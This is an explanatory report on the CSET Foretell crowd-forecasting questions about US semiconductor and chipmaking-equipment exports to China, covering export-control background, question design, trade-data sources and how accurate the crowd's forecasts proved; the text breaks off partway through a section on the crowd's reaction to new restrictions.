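# CSET Foretell forecasts of US semiconductor exports to China

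## What was Foretell, and why did it ask about chip exports to China?

Foretell was a crowd-forecasting pilot on technology and security policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran it from 2020 until January 2022. Participants gave probabilities for the possible answers to questions about the near future, such as whether a company would face a new trade restriction by a certain date, and the platform combined their answers into one crowd forecast. In November 2020 and again in April 2021, Foretell asked participants to forecast the dollar value of US semiconductor chip exports to China and, separately, of US exports to China of chipmaking equipment, the machines used to make and test chips. The US government was then tightening its export controls on some of China's largest technology companies, and it was unclear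 how much trade those controls would stop.

### From CSET pilot to closed archive

Michael Page, whom CSET names as the project's lead, and two colleagues explained the idea behind it in *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020). They started from a problem that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors had pointed out, which is that a forecasting question must be specific enough to settle, and this rules out the big questions policymakers care about. An official may want to know whether tensions between the United States and China will rise over the next five years, but no database records tension. Page and colleagues therefore broke a scenario three to seven years away into predictors, meaning the trends that would come before it, and chose one or more observable metrics for each, such as the value of trade between the two countries. Forecasters saw the past values of a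 metric and predicted the next ones. CSET could then compare the crowd's forecast with a projection of past data to see whether the crowd expected a break from the trend.

Page and colleagues hoped that analysts could make policy disputes more manageable by reducing them to measurable uncertainties. Their example was the effect of an export control on US semiconductor manufacturers, so the chip questions closely matched the pilot's purpose.

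In October 2020 Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. Far fewer answered any single question. The first question on chip exports, which survives as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020), drew 79 forecasts from 62 people, so at least 45 of them forecast only once.

CSET stopped running Foretell at the start of 2022. On 31 January, Russell (2022) announced in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that Foretell had joined a larger programme, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland, where Adam Russell was chief scientist, ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company that had built the forecasting platform. Open Philanthropy funded INFER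 with a grant. By then more than 2,000 people had taken part in Foretell. Under INFER, US government policymakers were to define the questions, which CSET's researchers had done before. Foretell's questions on exports in 2022 were still open at the handover, so INFER's operators ran them until they closed.

The research organisation RAND partnered with Cultivate Labs in February 2024 and relaunched the platform under a new name that September, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). That programme has since ended too, leaving a permanent read-only archive. In it, the RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons. The archive preserves the 298 scored questions, out of 409 published, with their outcomes and how the crowd forecast changed over time. Individual forecasts are no longer visible.

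### Why chips and chipmaking equipment are separate levers

In 2020 China imported most of the chips it used. It was also building its own chip factories, known as fabs, and equipping them with imported machines. It relied on the United States, Taiwan and South Korea for the most advanced chips, and on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands for advanced equipment. Five companies led the world in equipment. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists three as American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one as Japanese (Tokyo Electron) and one as Dutch (ASML).

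A government that wants to limit China's access to chips can therefore block sales of either chips or the equipment used to make them. Stopping chip sales hurts Chinese buyers immediately, but also gives them a strong reason to make chips at home. If the government stops equipment sales instead, the chip trade continues, and China has to keep importing chips because it cannot build the factories to replace those imports. Foretell's staff wrote in the background text of every question on chip or equipment trade that without imported equipment, China would remain dependent on imported chips.

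Page and Saif M. Khan, a CSET research fellow who studied semiconductor supply chains, built four scenarios from the two levers and published them on the CSET Foretell blog on 15 December 2020.

| | China can import equipment | China cannot import equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **China can import chips** | China imports chips while building up its own production | China stays dependent on imported chips |
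| **China cannot import chips** | China builds up its own production under pressure | China loses access to advanced chips |

With access to both goods, China would keep buying foreign chips while its own industry grew. In the CSET Foretell post, Khan and Page cited a projection that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would rise from 15 percent in 2020 to 24 percent by 2030. American and allied companies would profit for some years, but their governments would slowly lose the ability to deny chips to buyers such as Chinese state bodies. Even so, Khan and Page thought Chinese chipmakers had only a small chance of building fabs able to make the most advanced chips.

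If the United States and its allies restricted exports of chipmaking equipment but not chips, China's plans for new advanced fabs would stall. Its existing advanced fabs would struggle too, because their equipment needs continual servicing by the foreign companies that sell it. China would keep buying chips, and the allies could still cut off those sales later. Equipment makers would lose some revenue at first but recover it as chipmakers built more fabs outside China.

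In their account, restricting chips but not equipment has nearly the opposite effect. China would heavily subsidize its chipmakers, which would spend part of the money on foreign equipment. Much of the new capacity would use older technology, but it would still reduce foreign governments' leverage. US chip companies would lose the Chinese market and the research funding it provides, while American, Japanese and Dutch equipment companies would flourish. A control on chips alone could therefore push US chip exports down and US equipment exports up. A single total for "semiconductor exports" would hide both changes, which is a good reason to ask about the two goods separately.

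In the last scenario, with both goods restricted, China's economic, technological and military development would suffer, and the world's chip supply chain would eventually split into one for China and one for everyone else. Khan and Page also expected lasting harm to American and allied companies and slower innovation across the industry.

To follow which way the world was moving, they chose seven metrics. Three concern access to foreign chips:

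- all Chinese chip imports
- US chip exports to China
- changes in chip export policy

Four concern access to foreign equipment:

- all Chinese equipment imports
- US equipment exports to China
- the share of the top five equipment makers' revenue that comes from Chinese customers
- changes in equipment export policy, such as new controls on Chinese chipmakers

US exports are two of the seven metrics, and Khan and Page meant them to be read alongside the others. Comparing them with China's total imports gives the American share of the trade. If US exports fell while China's total imports held steady, that would suggest that companies from other countries had taken over the sales. Khan and Page also noted that Chinese policy and growth could affect the same figures, since state subsidies might raise purchases of equipment and a larger technology sector might buy more chips.

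### The kinds of US export control

US export controls usually require exporters to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The effect of a control depends heavily on how readily the bureau grants licences. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) describes the system as it stood a month before Foretell opened its export questions.

Some controls apply to goods on the Commerce Control List, which need a licence for export to any Chinese buyer, public or private. In 2020 the list covered the extreme ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuit patterns, and some machines for depositing material on silicon wafers or implanting ions in them, but not etching machines or process-control tools. It also covered field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase, but not graphics processors.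 Licensing officers decided applications case by case and had historically approved most of them. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, which Khan attributed especially to a decline in the number of American machines subject to controls.

Other controls apply to particular buyers. Exports to organisations on the Entity List need a licence, often for every item under the bureau's authority, including goods that anyone else in China could buy freely. About 180 Chinese entities were on the list in October 2020. The bureau applied a "presumption of denial" to many of them, which in practice is close to a ban. Khan illustrates the list's effect with Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that had just built a $6 billion plant when the United States listed it in October 2018 over alleged theft of trade secrets. Applied Materials staff left the site the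 same day, engineers from other suppliers soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

Military end-use controls apply to exports to any Chinese organisation that will use the items for military purposes. The exporter has to judge whether a buyer will do so. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020), the Commerce Department often settles the question by notifying the chip industry that a particular company falls under the rule. The controls cover many kinds of chips and equipment, though fewer than a typical Entity List entry does.

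### The restrictions on Huawei and SMIC, and the rules of October 2022

The events relevant to Foretell's questions began with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the US Entity List, effective 16 May 2019. The rule, published five days later, cited a US indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran. Suppliers now needed a licence to send these companies any item under the bureau's authority, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

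Several US chip companies stopped supplying Huawei, but Khan found that others worked around the listing by manufacturing abroad. The listing had not widened the rules on re-exports, which are shipments of controlled items from one foreign country to another. Huawei could therefore still get chips from factories outside the United States, such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

The bureau closed this gap in 2020. A rule effective 15 May and published on 19 May (Federal Register, 2020) required a foreign factory to get a US licence before supplying Huawei with chips of Huawei's own design, if essential machines in the factory were the product of certain American technology. Chips already in production on 15 May were exempt if they shipped before 14 September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), published on 20 August, listed more affiliates,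 ended a temporary licence and amended the May rule. By October, in Khan's reading, the combined rules prevented Huawei from obtaining chips from any factory in the world that used American equipment. Chips shipped from Taiwan to China are not American exports, so the direct effect of these rules would hardly appear in the figures that Foretell later asked about.

Next, in September 2020, the US Department of Commerce notified the chip industry that military end-use controls applied to SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading chipmaker. Khan's October brief already lists the company among those under such controls. On 18 December 2020 the department announced the stronger measure of adding SMIC to the Entity List, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military industry (*Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List*, 2020).

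The listing was milder than Huawei's. The law firm WSGR explained that officials would presume denial only for items uniquely required to make the most advanced chips, at 10 nanometres or below. They would review everything else case by case, so equipment for older generations could still be sold with the bureau's approval. Three days after the announcement, members of Congress complained in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) that the rules would be "utterly ineffective". Anyone forecasting exports that winter had to guess how readily officials would grant licences.

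The United States released its broadest restrictions almost two years later, on 7 October 2022 according to DIGITIMES Research. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, they controlled advanced computing chips, computers containing such chips and certain chipmaking items, and required licences for specific activities of "U.S. persons". These rules applied to whole classes of goods and uses in China, whereas the measures against Huawei and SMIC had each targeted one company and its affiliates.

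### Where the forecasting questions fall

Foretell asked about the trade conflict well before it asked about chip exports. On 18 June 2020, prompted by the May rule on Huawei, it posted a question about possible Chinese retaliation against Apple, Qualcomm, Cisco or Boeing, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. By early August forecasters were also estimating total trade in goods between the United States and China. On 16 September Foretell posted the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), with a deadline of 14 October. The final crowd forecast was 18 percent. The United States had not listed SMIC by the deadline, but did so nine weeks later.

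The earliest chip-export question in the surviving archive opened on 11 November 2020 and covered the first half of 2021. A matching question on equipment opened the same day. The archive keeps only scored questions, so an older one that was never scored could be missing. That seems unlikely, since Foretell's staff mentioned only one earlier version when they introduced the chip-export question for 2022.

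Foretell asked both questions on 11 November, after Huawei's listing, the 2020 rules on foreign-made chips and the first notice on SMIC, so forecasters could take all of these into account from the start. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's copy of the equipment question, Foretell's staff reminded forecasters of the September restriction on SMIC and added that Washington was considering further steps. The text of the chip question has no such reminder. Foretell added questions on China's total imports of both goods on 18 November and one on the equipment makers' revenue on 4 December. On 15 December it asked how many other leading Chinese chipmakers would face new controls in 2021. It left out SMIC because the company had just been through one round of controls, and a second round followed on 18 December.

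Of the measures described above, only SMIC's addition to the Entity List happened while the first chip-export question was open. Forecasters had about ten weeks to take it into account before the question closed on 1 March 2021, four months before the forecast period ended.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021) covered chip exports in all of 2022. It and its counterpart on equipment stayed open much longer, from 20 April 2021 to 1 January 2023. Forecasters could still revise their answers when the October 2022 rules came out, but more than nine months of that year's trade had already taken place.

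## How were the questions worded and settled?

Foretell asked four questions about US exports to China, one on chips and one on chipmaking equipment for each of two periods.

| Goods | Period | Opened | Closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | First half of 2021 | 11 November 2020 | 1 March 2021 | Settled 23 September 2021 |
| Equipment | First half of 2021 | 11 November 2020 | 1 March 2021 | Voided |
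| Chips | All of 2022 | 20 April 2021 | 1 January 2023 | Settled 28 August 2023 |
| Equipment | All of 2022 | 20 April 2021 | 1 January 2023 | Settled |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative gives the closing time of the first equipment question as 04:59 UTC, which is 11:59 p.m. in Washington. In Washington time, forecasters had until the end of February 2021 to answer that question and until the end of December 31, 2022 to answer the 2022 equipment question.

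### The answer ranges

Forecasters did not name a single dollar figure. They divided 100 percent of probability among five answer ranges, and the range that contained the actual value became the correct answer. For chips in the first half of 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists these:

- less than $3.9 billion
- more than $3.9 billion, up to and including $4.5 billion
- $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion, inclusive
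- $5.1 billion to $5.7 billion, inclusive
- more than $5.7 billion

The answer ranges have small errors at their boundaries. A value of exactly $3.9 billion falls in no range, while exactly $4.5 billion or $5.1 billion falls in two. This was very unlikely to matter, because trade statistics are reported to the dollar. The open-ended ranges at the top and bottom are a more important limit, because a forecaster who expected $6 billion and one who expected $9 billion would both have put their probability on the same answer.

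For 2022, Foretell's staff widened the ranges to cover a full year. The chip ranges had boundaries at $8.5 billion, $10 billion, $11.5 billion and $13 billion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the equipment ranges had boundaries at $5 billion, $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion. The staff also moved the chip ranges upward. Doubling the earlier half-year boundaries would have given a scale from $7.8 billion to $11.4 billion.

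Each question came with background text, a graph of past values, and a link to the data behind the graph. Forecasters could ask the staff to clarify wording they found unclear.

### What the trade codes cover

Foretell's staff used Harmonized System (HS) codes to decide which goods counted as "chips" or "equipment" when settling a question. Customs authorities around the world use these codes to classify traded goods. A four-digit code is a broad heading, and two more digits narrow it to a subheading. The United States adds further digits in Schedule B, its export classification.

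For chips, the staff used one heading, 8542, which the U.S. Census Bureau describes in Schedule B as electronic integrated circuits and their parts. It includes processors, controllers, memory chips and amplifiers. Simpler semiconductor devices, such as single diodes and transistors, fall under heading 8541, along with light-emitting diodes and solar cells. Foretell's chip questions therefore left out part of what the industry calls semiconductors, but they also kept solar panels out of the total.

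Foretell's equipment total covered five export codes. By far the broadest is 8486, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Schedule B* divides into machines for making wafers, machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits, machines for making flat panel displays, related machines, and parts and accessories. The related machines include those that make or repair masks (the stencils for circuit patterns), assemble finished chips, or move wafers around a factory. Because Foretell counted the whole heading, the total included machines for making displays, which are not ordinarily considered chipmaking equipment.

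Two of the other codes cover testing and inspection. Code 903082 is for instruments that measure or check the electrical properties of wafers and devices. Code 903141 is for optical instruments that inspect wafers, devices or masks, as the U.S. Census Bureau describes them.

The remaining two codes, 854311 and 901041, were obsolete long before Foretell asked its questions. The first covered ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical behaviour. The second covered machines that draw circuit patterns directly onto a wafer. Customs authorities created heading 8486 in the 2007 revision of the Harmonized System to group chipmaking machines that had been scattered across the classification. A conversion table from the World Customs Organization (2005), the body that maintains the system, puts both old codes into the new subheading 8486.20.

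The World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables 2002-2007* use the prefix "ex" to mark old codes from which only some goods moved. Neither 8543.11 nor 9010.41 has the prefix in the entry for 8486.20, which indicates that all the goods under both codes moved there. The organisation published the table as a guide without legal force, but the American classification is consistent with it, since neither old code appears in the Schedule B lists.

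Some databases still report trade under older editions of the Harmonized System, so a search for an obsolete code may return a small amount of trade. The trade-data site OEC's *854311 (Harmonized System 1996 for 6-digit)* lists $730 of world trade under the ion-implanter code in 2018. Foretell's two obsolete codes were almost certainly harmless, because they added next to nothing to the total and 8486 already covered the machines they once described.

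### UN Comtrade and the US Census Bureau

All four questions named UN Comtrade, the United Nations database of trade figures reported by national governments, as the source for settling them. Foretell's staff had used US Census Bureau figures to settle a question on total US goods trade with China in 2020, imports and exports combined (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will total U.S. trade volume with China*, 2020). They gave no reason for the difference. Comtrade has the practical advantage of covering many countries, and the chip and equipment questions belonged to a group that also asked about China's imports from the whole world.

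The Census Bureau still matters for the Comtrade questions, because it compiles the official statistics on US trade. Its definitions are the best guide to what an American export figure contains. The bureau does not estimate exports from a survey. By law, exporters or their agents must file an electronic record of each shipment, and the bureau adds up the records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Guide to the U.S. International Trade Statistical Program* sets out the main rules:

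- **Value.** The figure is the transaction price plus the cost of getting the goods to the American port, airport or border crossing. It leaves out loading and international freight. Statisticians call this the "free alongside ship" value.
- **Date.** A shipment counts in the month it leaves the United States, even if it arrives in China the next month.
- **Destination.** A shipment counts under the country where the buyer will use or further process the goods, as far as the shipper knows. If the shipper does not know, it counts under the last country to which the shipper knows the goods are going in the same form.
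- **Sales.** The statistics follow the physical movement of goods, whether or not anyone has sold them. A company that sends parts to its own Chinese branch adds to US exports.

The destination rule particularly affects chips because they are small and often pass through distributors. If an American company sends chips to a distributor in Singapore without knowing who will finally use them, they count as exports to Singapore, even if the distributor later sells them to a Chinese factory. Foretell's questions referred only to "China", without specifying whether that included Hong Kong.

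Revisions could also cause confusion. Each month's data include a small number of shipments from earlier months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the monthly trade report with the Census Bureau. The Census Bureau also revises the previous month's totals, both overall and for broad categories of use. None of the four questions gave a date on which Foretell's staff would read the figure from Comtrade, or a rule for handling later changes to it. Such a rule would have mattered only if the value had been very close to a boundary between two ranges.

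### The clarification on re-exports

On 15 June 2021, eight weeks after the 2022 questions opened, Foretell's staff added a clarification to the one on equipment. They told forecasters to select only "Exports", and not "Re-exports" as well, when looking up figures in Comtrade.

In trade statistics, unlike in export-control law, a re-export is a foreign-made good that enters a country and leaves again in substantially the same condition. A Japanese-made machine that an American company imports and then sends to China unchanged is a US re-export. If the company does enough work on the machine in the United States to change its form or raise its value, the Census Bureau counts it as a domestic export instead. Goods that only pass through the United States between two other countries count as neither.

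Comtrade's export figure already includes re-exports. The separate re-export figure shows how much of that total is foreign goods, so adding the two figures counts the foreign goods twice.

Suppose, for example, that in one year the United States sends China $6.4 billion of American-made equipment and $0.4 billion of foreign-made equipment that it had earlier imported. Comtrade would show exports of $6.8 billion and re-exports of $0.4 billion. The correct total is $6.8 billion, which is in the $6 billion to $7 billion range. Someone who added both figures would count the re-exports twice, get $7.2 billion, and pick the next range up.

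The archived page for the 2022 chip question has no such note, although the same arithmetic applies to chips. Forecasters who used Comtrade to estimate the trend could have made this mistake on any of the four questions, including the two that closed before the clarification.

### The voided equipment question

Foretell's administrators voided the question on equipment exports in the first half of 2021, citing "a data error", and pointed forecasters to a new version for 2022. Neither the notice on the old question nor the text of the new one explains the error.

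There is no evidence that the error was connected with the double counting of re-exports, although both concern equipment data and the staff dealt with both in 2021. The clarification came two months after the replacement question opened, and it did not mention the earlier question. The replacement used the same five HS codes and the same database, which suggests that the staff did not blame either. A mistake in the past values the staff had given forecasters would fit the description, but so would several other mistakes.

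The 2022 question was a new forecasting task, although the staff called it a reissue. It covered a different period that was twice as long, so forecasts on the old question could not carry over. Only three of the four questions can therefore show how well the crowd did, and only the one on chips in the first half of 2021 tests the crowd's forecasts over a short period.

### How much data forecasters had

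Foretell settled the total-trade question on 5 February 2021, so the Census Bureau's figures for all of 2020 were available within 36 days of the end of the year. This gives a rough idea of how quickly American figures come out.

If the figures for January 2021 took equally long, they appeared around 8 March, a week after the question on chip exports in the first half of 2021 closed. Forecasters therefore probably had no official figure for any of those six months.

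When Foretell's staff introduced the 2022 chip question, they said the crowd had made its earlier forecasts before data for the second half of 2020 were available. Yet the Census Bureau had published its figures for total trade in 2020 more than three weeks before the earlier question closed. The detailed chip figures probably reached Comtrade after the Census Bureau published those totals, though the staff may have meant only that most people had forecast before February. A forecaster who relied on Comtrade would have had to look two half-years ahead, from the first half of 2020 to the first half of 2021.

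The questions for 2022, by contrast, stayed open until the end of the year. With the same delay of about five weeks, forecasters could have seen Census figures for January to October 2022 before the deadline, but November's would have come a few days too late. Someone who followed the monthly releases could add up the first ten months and estimate only the last two.

Many participants seem to have updated their answers. The 2022 chip question drew 606 forecasts from 72 people, or about eight each, whereas the earlier one drew little more than one per person. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 638 forecasts from 82 people on equipment. The longer opening period would have produced more updates in any case, but it also changed what the final crowd forecast measures. In March 2021 that forecast was a prediction about months still to come, whereas by the end of December 2022 it was mostly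 an estimate of a nearly complete total. The crowd's forecasts from 2021 are therefore a better test of whether it could foresee the year's trade.

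## How did the crowd's forecasts compare with what happened?

Foretell's crowd badly underestimated US chip exports to China in the first half of 2021, giving the correct answer range a probability of 11 percent. It did much better on chip exports in 2022, giving the correct range 71 percent. For equipment exports in 2022, it gave the correct range 30 percent and the range just above it 51 percent. The table lists these results and those of eight related questions, using the crowd's final forecast for each.

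| Question | Forecasters | Crowd's most likely answer | What happened | Probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | 62 | $4.5–5.1 billion (34%) | More than $5.7 billion | 11% |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | 72 | $8.5–10 billion (71%) | $8.5–10 billion | 71% |
| US equipment exports to China, 2022 | 82 | $6–7 billion (51%) | $5–6 billion | 30% |
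| All Chinese chip imports, 2021 | 59 | $300–340 billion (46%) | More than $380 billion | 8% |
| All Chinese chip imports, 2022 | 70 | $380–410 billion (40%) | More than $410 billion | 36% |
| All Chinese equipment imports, 2021 | 59 | $30–40 billion (38%) | $40–50 billion | 13% |
| All Chinese equipment imports, 2022 | 63 | $35–45 billion (53%) | $35–45 billion | 53% |
| Share of top five equipment makers' revenue from China, 2021 | 63 | 25–30% (44%) | 25–30% | 44% |
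| New US controls on five Chinese chipmakers, 2021 | 88 | None (64%) | None | 64% |
| Total US-China goods trade, 2021 | 69 | $480–560 billion (46%) | More than $640 billion | 9% |
| Total US-China goods trade, 2022 | 62 | $525–650 billion (56%) | $650–775 billion | 30% |

### How far off the first chip forecast was

The crowd gave a 68 percent chance that chip exports in the first half of 2021 would be $5.1 billion or less. Its mean forecast was $5 billion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

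The archive records only that the true value was above $5.7 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Preliminary* releases give a more exact figure. In 2020 and 2021, the bureau published these early monthly figures on US exports to China to monitor a trade agreement between the two countries. They include heading 8542, the code Foretell used for chips.

| Month | Chip exports to China | Published |
|---|---|---|
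| November 2020 | $872 million | 23 December 2020 |
| December 2020 | $978 million | 27 January 2021 |
| January 2021 | $855 million | 25 February 2021 |
| February 2021 | $923 million | 25 March 2021 |
| March 2021 | $1,169 million | 26 April 2021 |
| April 2021 | $1,067 million | 25 May 2021 |
| May 2021 | $1,234 million | 25 June 2021 |
| June 2021 | $1,354 million | 26 July 2021 |

Exports for the six months of 2021 totaled $6.60 billion, about 32 percent more than the crowd's mean forecast. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Explanatory Notes* put preliminary values at 98 percent or more of final values, so the final total was probably no higher than about $6.7 billion. The *Explanatory Notes* do not specify whether the series includes re-exports of foreign-made goods. If it excludes them, the Comtrade figure would be even higher. Either way, the result was far above the $5.7 billion boundary.

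Forecasters had one official figure for the period. The regular trade report for January came too late for them, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Preliminary* (2021) release for that month appeared a few days before the question closed on 1 March. Multiplying the average of the three latest months by six would have given $5.4 billion, which is closer to the actual total than the crowd's $5 billion but still in the wrong range. Most of the error came from a rise that began afterwards. The bureau counted 58 percent more chip exports in June than in January.

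The crowd's mean forecast was very close to $4.98 billion, the total for six months of chip exports at the June 2020 level. Exports that month were $830 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Preliminary* (2020) release. Many forecasters may not have seen data for the second half of 2020, and so may have expected trade to continue at the level on the question's graph, although exports had already risen.

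### Scoring the export forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. For each answer range, subtract the probability from 1 if the range was correct, or from 0 if it was not. Then square the differences and add them up. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast with all its probability on one wrong range scores 2. For chips in the first half of 2021, the calculation is:

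0.09² + 0.25² + 0.34² + 0.21² + (1 − 0.11)² = 1.02

The last term alone contributes 0.79. Someone with no knowledge of the subject could have put 20 percent on each range and scored 0.80, so the crowd did worse than an even spread. The crowd scored 0.12 for chips in 2022, which is very good, and 0.77 for equipment, which is barely better than an even spread.

The equipment score depends heavily on where Foretell's staff set a boundary. The actual value was $5,865,810,011, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. If exports had been 2.3 percent higher, they would have passed the $6 billion boundary, and the same forecast would have scored 0.35. The crowd's average forecast was about $6.4 billion if each range is taken at its midpoint and the open-ended ranges are treated as $1 billion wide. That is 9 percent too high, a much smaller error than the one on chips in 2021.

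The ordinary Brier score doesn't capture this because it doesn't account for the order of the ranges. It penalizes 51 percent on the range next to the correct one as much as 51 percent on the range farthest away. The ranked probability score accounts for order by measuring the error at each boundary between ranges. For example, the crowd gave a 32 percent chance that exports would be below $6 billion, and they were, so the squared error at that boundary is 0.68 squared. The score below is the average of the squared errors at the four boundaries, and lower is again better.

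| Question | Brier score: crowd | Brier score: even spread | Ranked score: crowd | Ranked score: even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, first half of 2021 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Chips, 2022 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Equipment, 2022 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The equipment forecast benefits from ranked scoring. If the crowd had swapped its probabilities for $6–7 billion and for more than $8 billion, its Brier score would still be 0.77, but its ranked score would worsen from 0.12 to 0.28. The first chip forecast scores worse than an even spread on both measures, because exports ended up in the top range and the crowd had put most of its probability on the middle and lower ranges.

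All these scores rate only the final forecast. The platform scored participants daily. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people who quit a question received no scores for the days after they left. A daily average would probably be worse for the 2022 chip question, since it would include forecasts made in 2021, before any data for 2022 were available.

Some forecasters were clearly more accurate than others on equipment. The top five had relative Brier scores between −0.30 and −0.22, where a negative score means a smaller error than other forecasters had.

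### The same error in other forecasts for 2021

The crowd also underestimated the other trade values for 2021. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports of* (2020), forecasters gave a 13 percent chance to the correct range for chipmaking equipment, $40 billion to $50 billion. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also shows that they gave only an 8 percent chance to the correct answer for Chinese chip imports, more than $380 billion. They gave a 9 percent chance that total goods trade between the United States and China would exceed $640 billion, which it did.

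Foretell's staff published the crowd's mean forecast for each of these when they opened the questions for 2022. The means were $33 billion for equipment imports, $325 billion for chip imports and $524 billion for total trade. The actual values were at least 21, 17 and 22 percent higher, respectively.

The crowd's forecasts were much too low on all four questions, including the one about US chip exports. These errors are better understood as one big mistake about trade in 2021 than as four separate ones, because a general rise in trade would push up all four values and many of the same people may have answered all four questions. If the outcomes had been independent and the crowd's probabilities sound, results at least this high on all four would occur about once in 7,000 times.

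Old data may have contributed to the total-trade forecast too. The background text, written in September 2020, stated that trade was on pace for $498 billion that year, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Trade in 2020 came to $560.1 billion, a figure published before the question closed. The crowd's mean forecast for 2021 was below that total. Forecasters may have expected trade to shrink, but it is more plausible that many of them had not revisited their forecasts since the new figure came out.

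Overestimating US export controls is unlikely to be the main reason the crowd's chip forecast was too low, because the crowd also underestimated total US-China trade and China's total imports. Total US-China trade includes soybeans, clothing and cars, which controls on chips and equipment do not affect. China's total imports include purchases from countries whose exports Washington could restrict only in part. The cause was therefore probably broader than the crowd's view of American policy.

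Forecasters did better on questions that did not depend on the overall level of trade. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) covered the share of the leading equipment makers' revenue that came from China in 2021. The crowd gave its highest probability, 44 percent, to the correct range of 25 to 30 percent. A worldwide boom in equipment sales would raise both Chinese revenue and total revenue, so a forecaster could fail to predict the boom and still get the share right.

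The crowd was also right about new export controls. Foretell asked how many of five Chinese chipmakers would face them in 2021: the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, and the contract manufacturers Hua Hong, Hua Li and XMC. The final forecast was 64 percent for none, 21 percent for one and 15 percent for two or more, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. None of the five faced new controls. One outcome cannot show whether 64 percent was the right level of confidence, but the forecast does show that most forecasters did not expect a rapid series of new restrictions. This is another reason to doubt that fear of controls drove the low export forecasts.

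### Foresight or published data in 2022?

The crowd gave the correct range a much higher probability on each of the 2022 semiconductor questions than on the chip-export and import questions for 2021. But by the time the 2022 questions closed, forecasters could have added up about ten months of US trade figures.

In the first half of 2021, US chip exports to China were running at an annual rate of $13.2 billion. Extending that rate would have put 2022 exports in the top range, more than $13 billion. By the last day, the crowd gave that range a 2 percent chance and gave $8.5 billion to $10 billion a 71 percent chance, so forecasters had at some point recognised that exports were well below the 2021 rate. It is unclear whether they predicted the decline or read about it afterwards, because the archive plots their daily forecasts on a chart but gives numbers only for the last day.

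The question on total US-China trade in 2022 is a useful comparison because it closed on 16 November 2021, before forecasters had any data for that year. They made 272 forecasts, updating their answers several times. The crowd's forecast was again too low. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, it put 30 percent on the correct range and 56 percent on the one below it. The Brier score was 0.81, about the same as if the crowd had spread its probability evenly across the ranges. Each range was $125 billion wide, which should have made the task easier.

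This comparison covers a different and much larger flow of goods, so it does not prove that the chip forecast was poor in 2021. It does suggest that published data account for much of the 71 percent. The participants may also have changed. A CSET Foretell post from 7 April 2021, two weeks before the 2022 questions opened, mentions a group of "Pro Forecasters" preparing for the new season. If they took part regularly, they could explain some of the improvement and many of the updates.

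The crowd had data on the equipment question but still forecast poorly. Its final forecast gave a 68 percent chance that exports in 2022 would total more than $6 billion and a 17 percent chance that they would total more than $7 billion. If exports had been spread evenly over the year, the first ten months would have totalled about $4.9 billion. Exports in November and December would then have had to run 14 percent above the earlier rate for the year's total to reach $6 billion, and at more than double that rate for it to reach $7 billion.

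There are two likely reasons why the crowd's forecast was too high. Exports may have been higher early in the year than at the end, so forecasters who extended the earlier rate overshot. The forecast probably also included old answers that people had not updated. The favourite range, $6 billion to $7 billion, would have been a natural first guess, because exports under the main equipment heading, 8486, were $567 million in January 2021 and $534 million in June, an annual rate of about $6.6 billion.

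The results on Chinese imports were mixed. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports of* (2021), the crowd gave the correct range for equipment imports in 2022 a 53 percent probability. Its forecast for chip imports was again slightly too low, with 40 percent on $380 billion to $410 billion and 36 percent on the correct answer, more than $410 billion, according to the initiative. The South China Morning Post reported that the number of chips China imported had been falling since early 2022 and was down 25.3 percent in November. Such news could have misled people because Foretell asked about the chips' dollar value, which doesn't necessarily fall when the number of units does.

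### What the crowd made of the restrictions

The two most important restrictions announced while export questions were open were SMIC's addition to the Entity List on 18 December 2020 and the broad rules of 7 October 2022. Ideally, one would compare the crowd's forecasts just before and after each date.

The archive has little to compare for SMIC. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's chart for the first chip question has date labels only for February 2021, and its line appears to begin that year, so it doesn't show any immediate reaction in December 2020.

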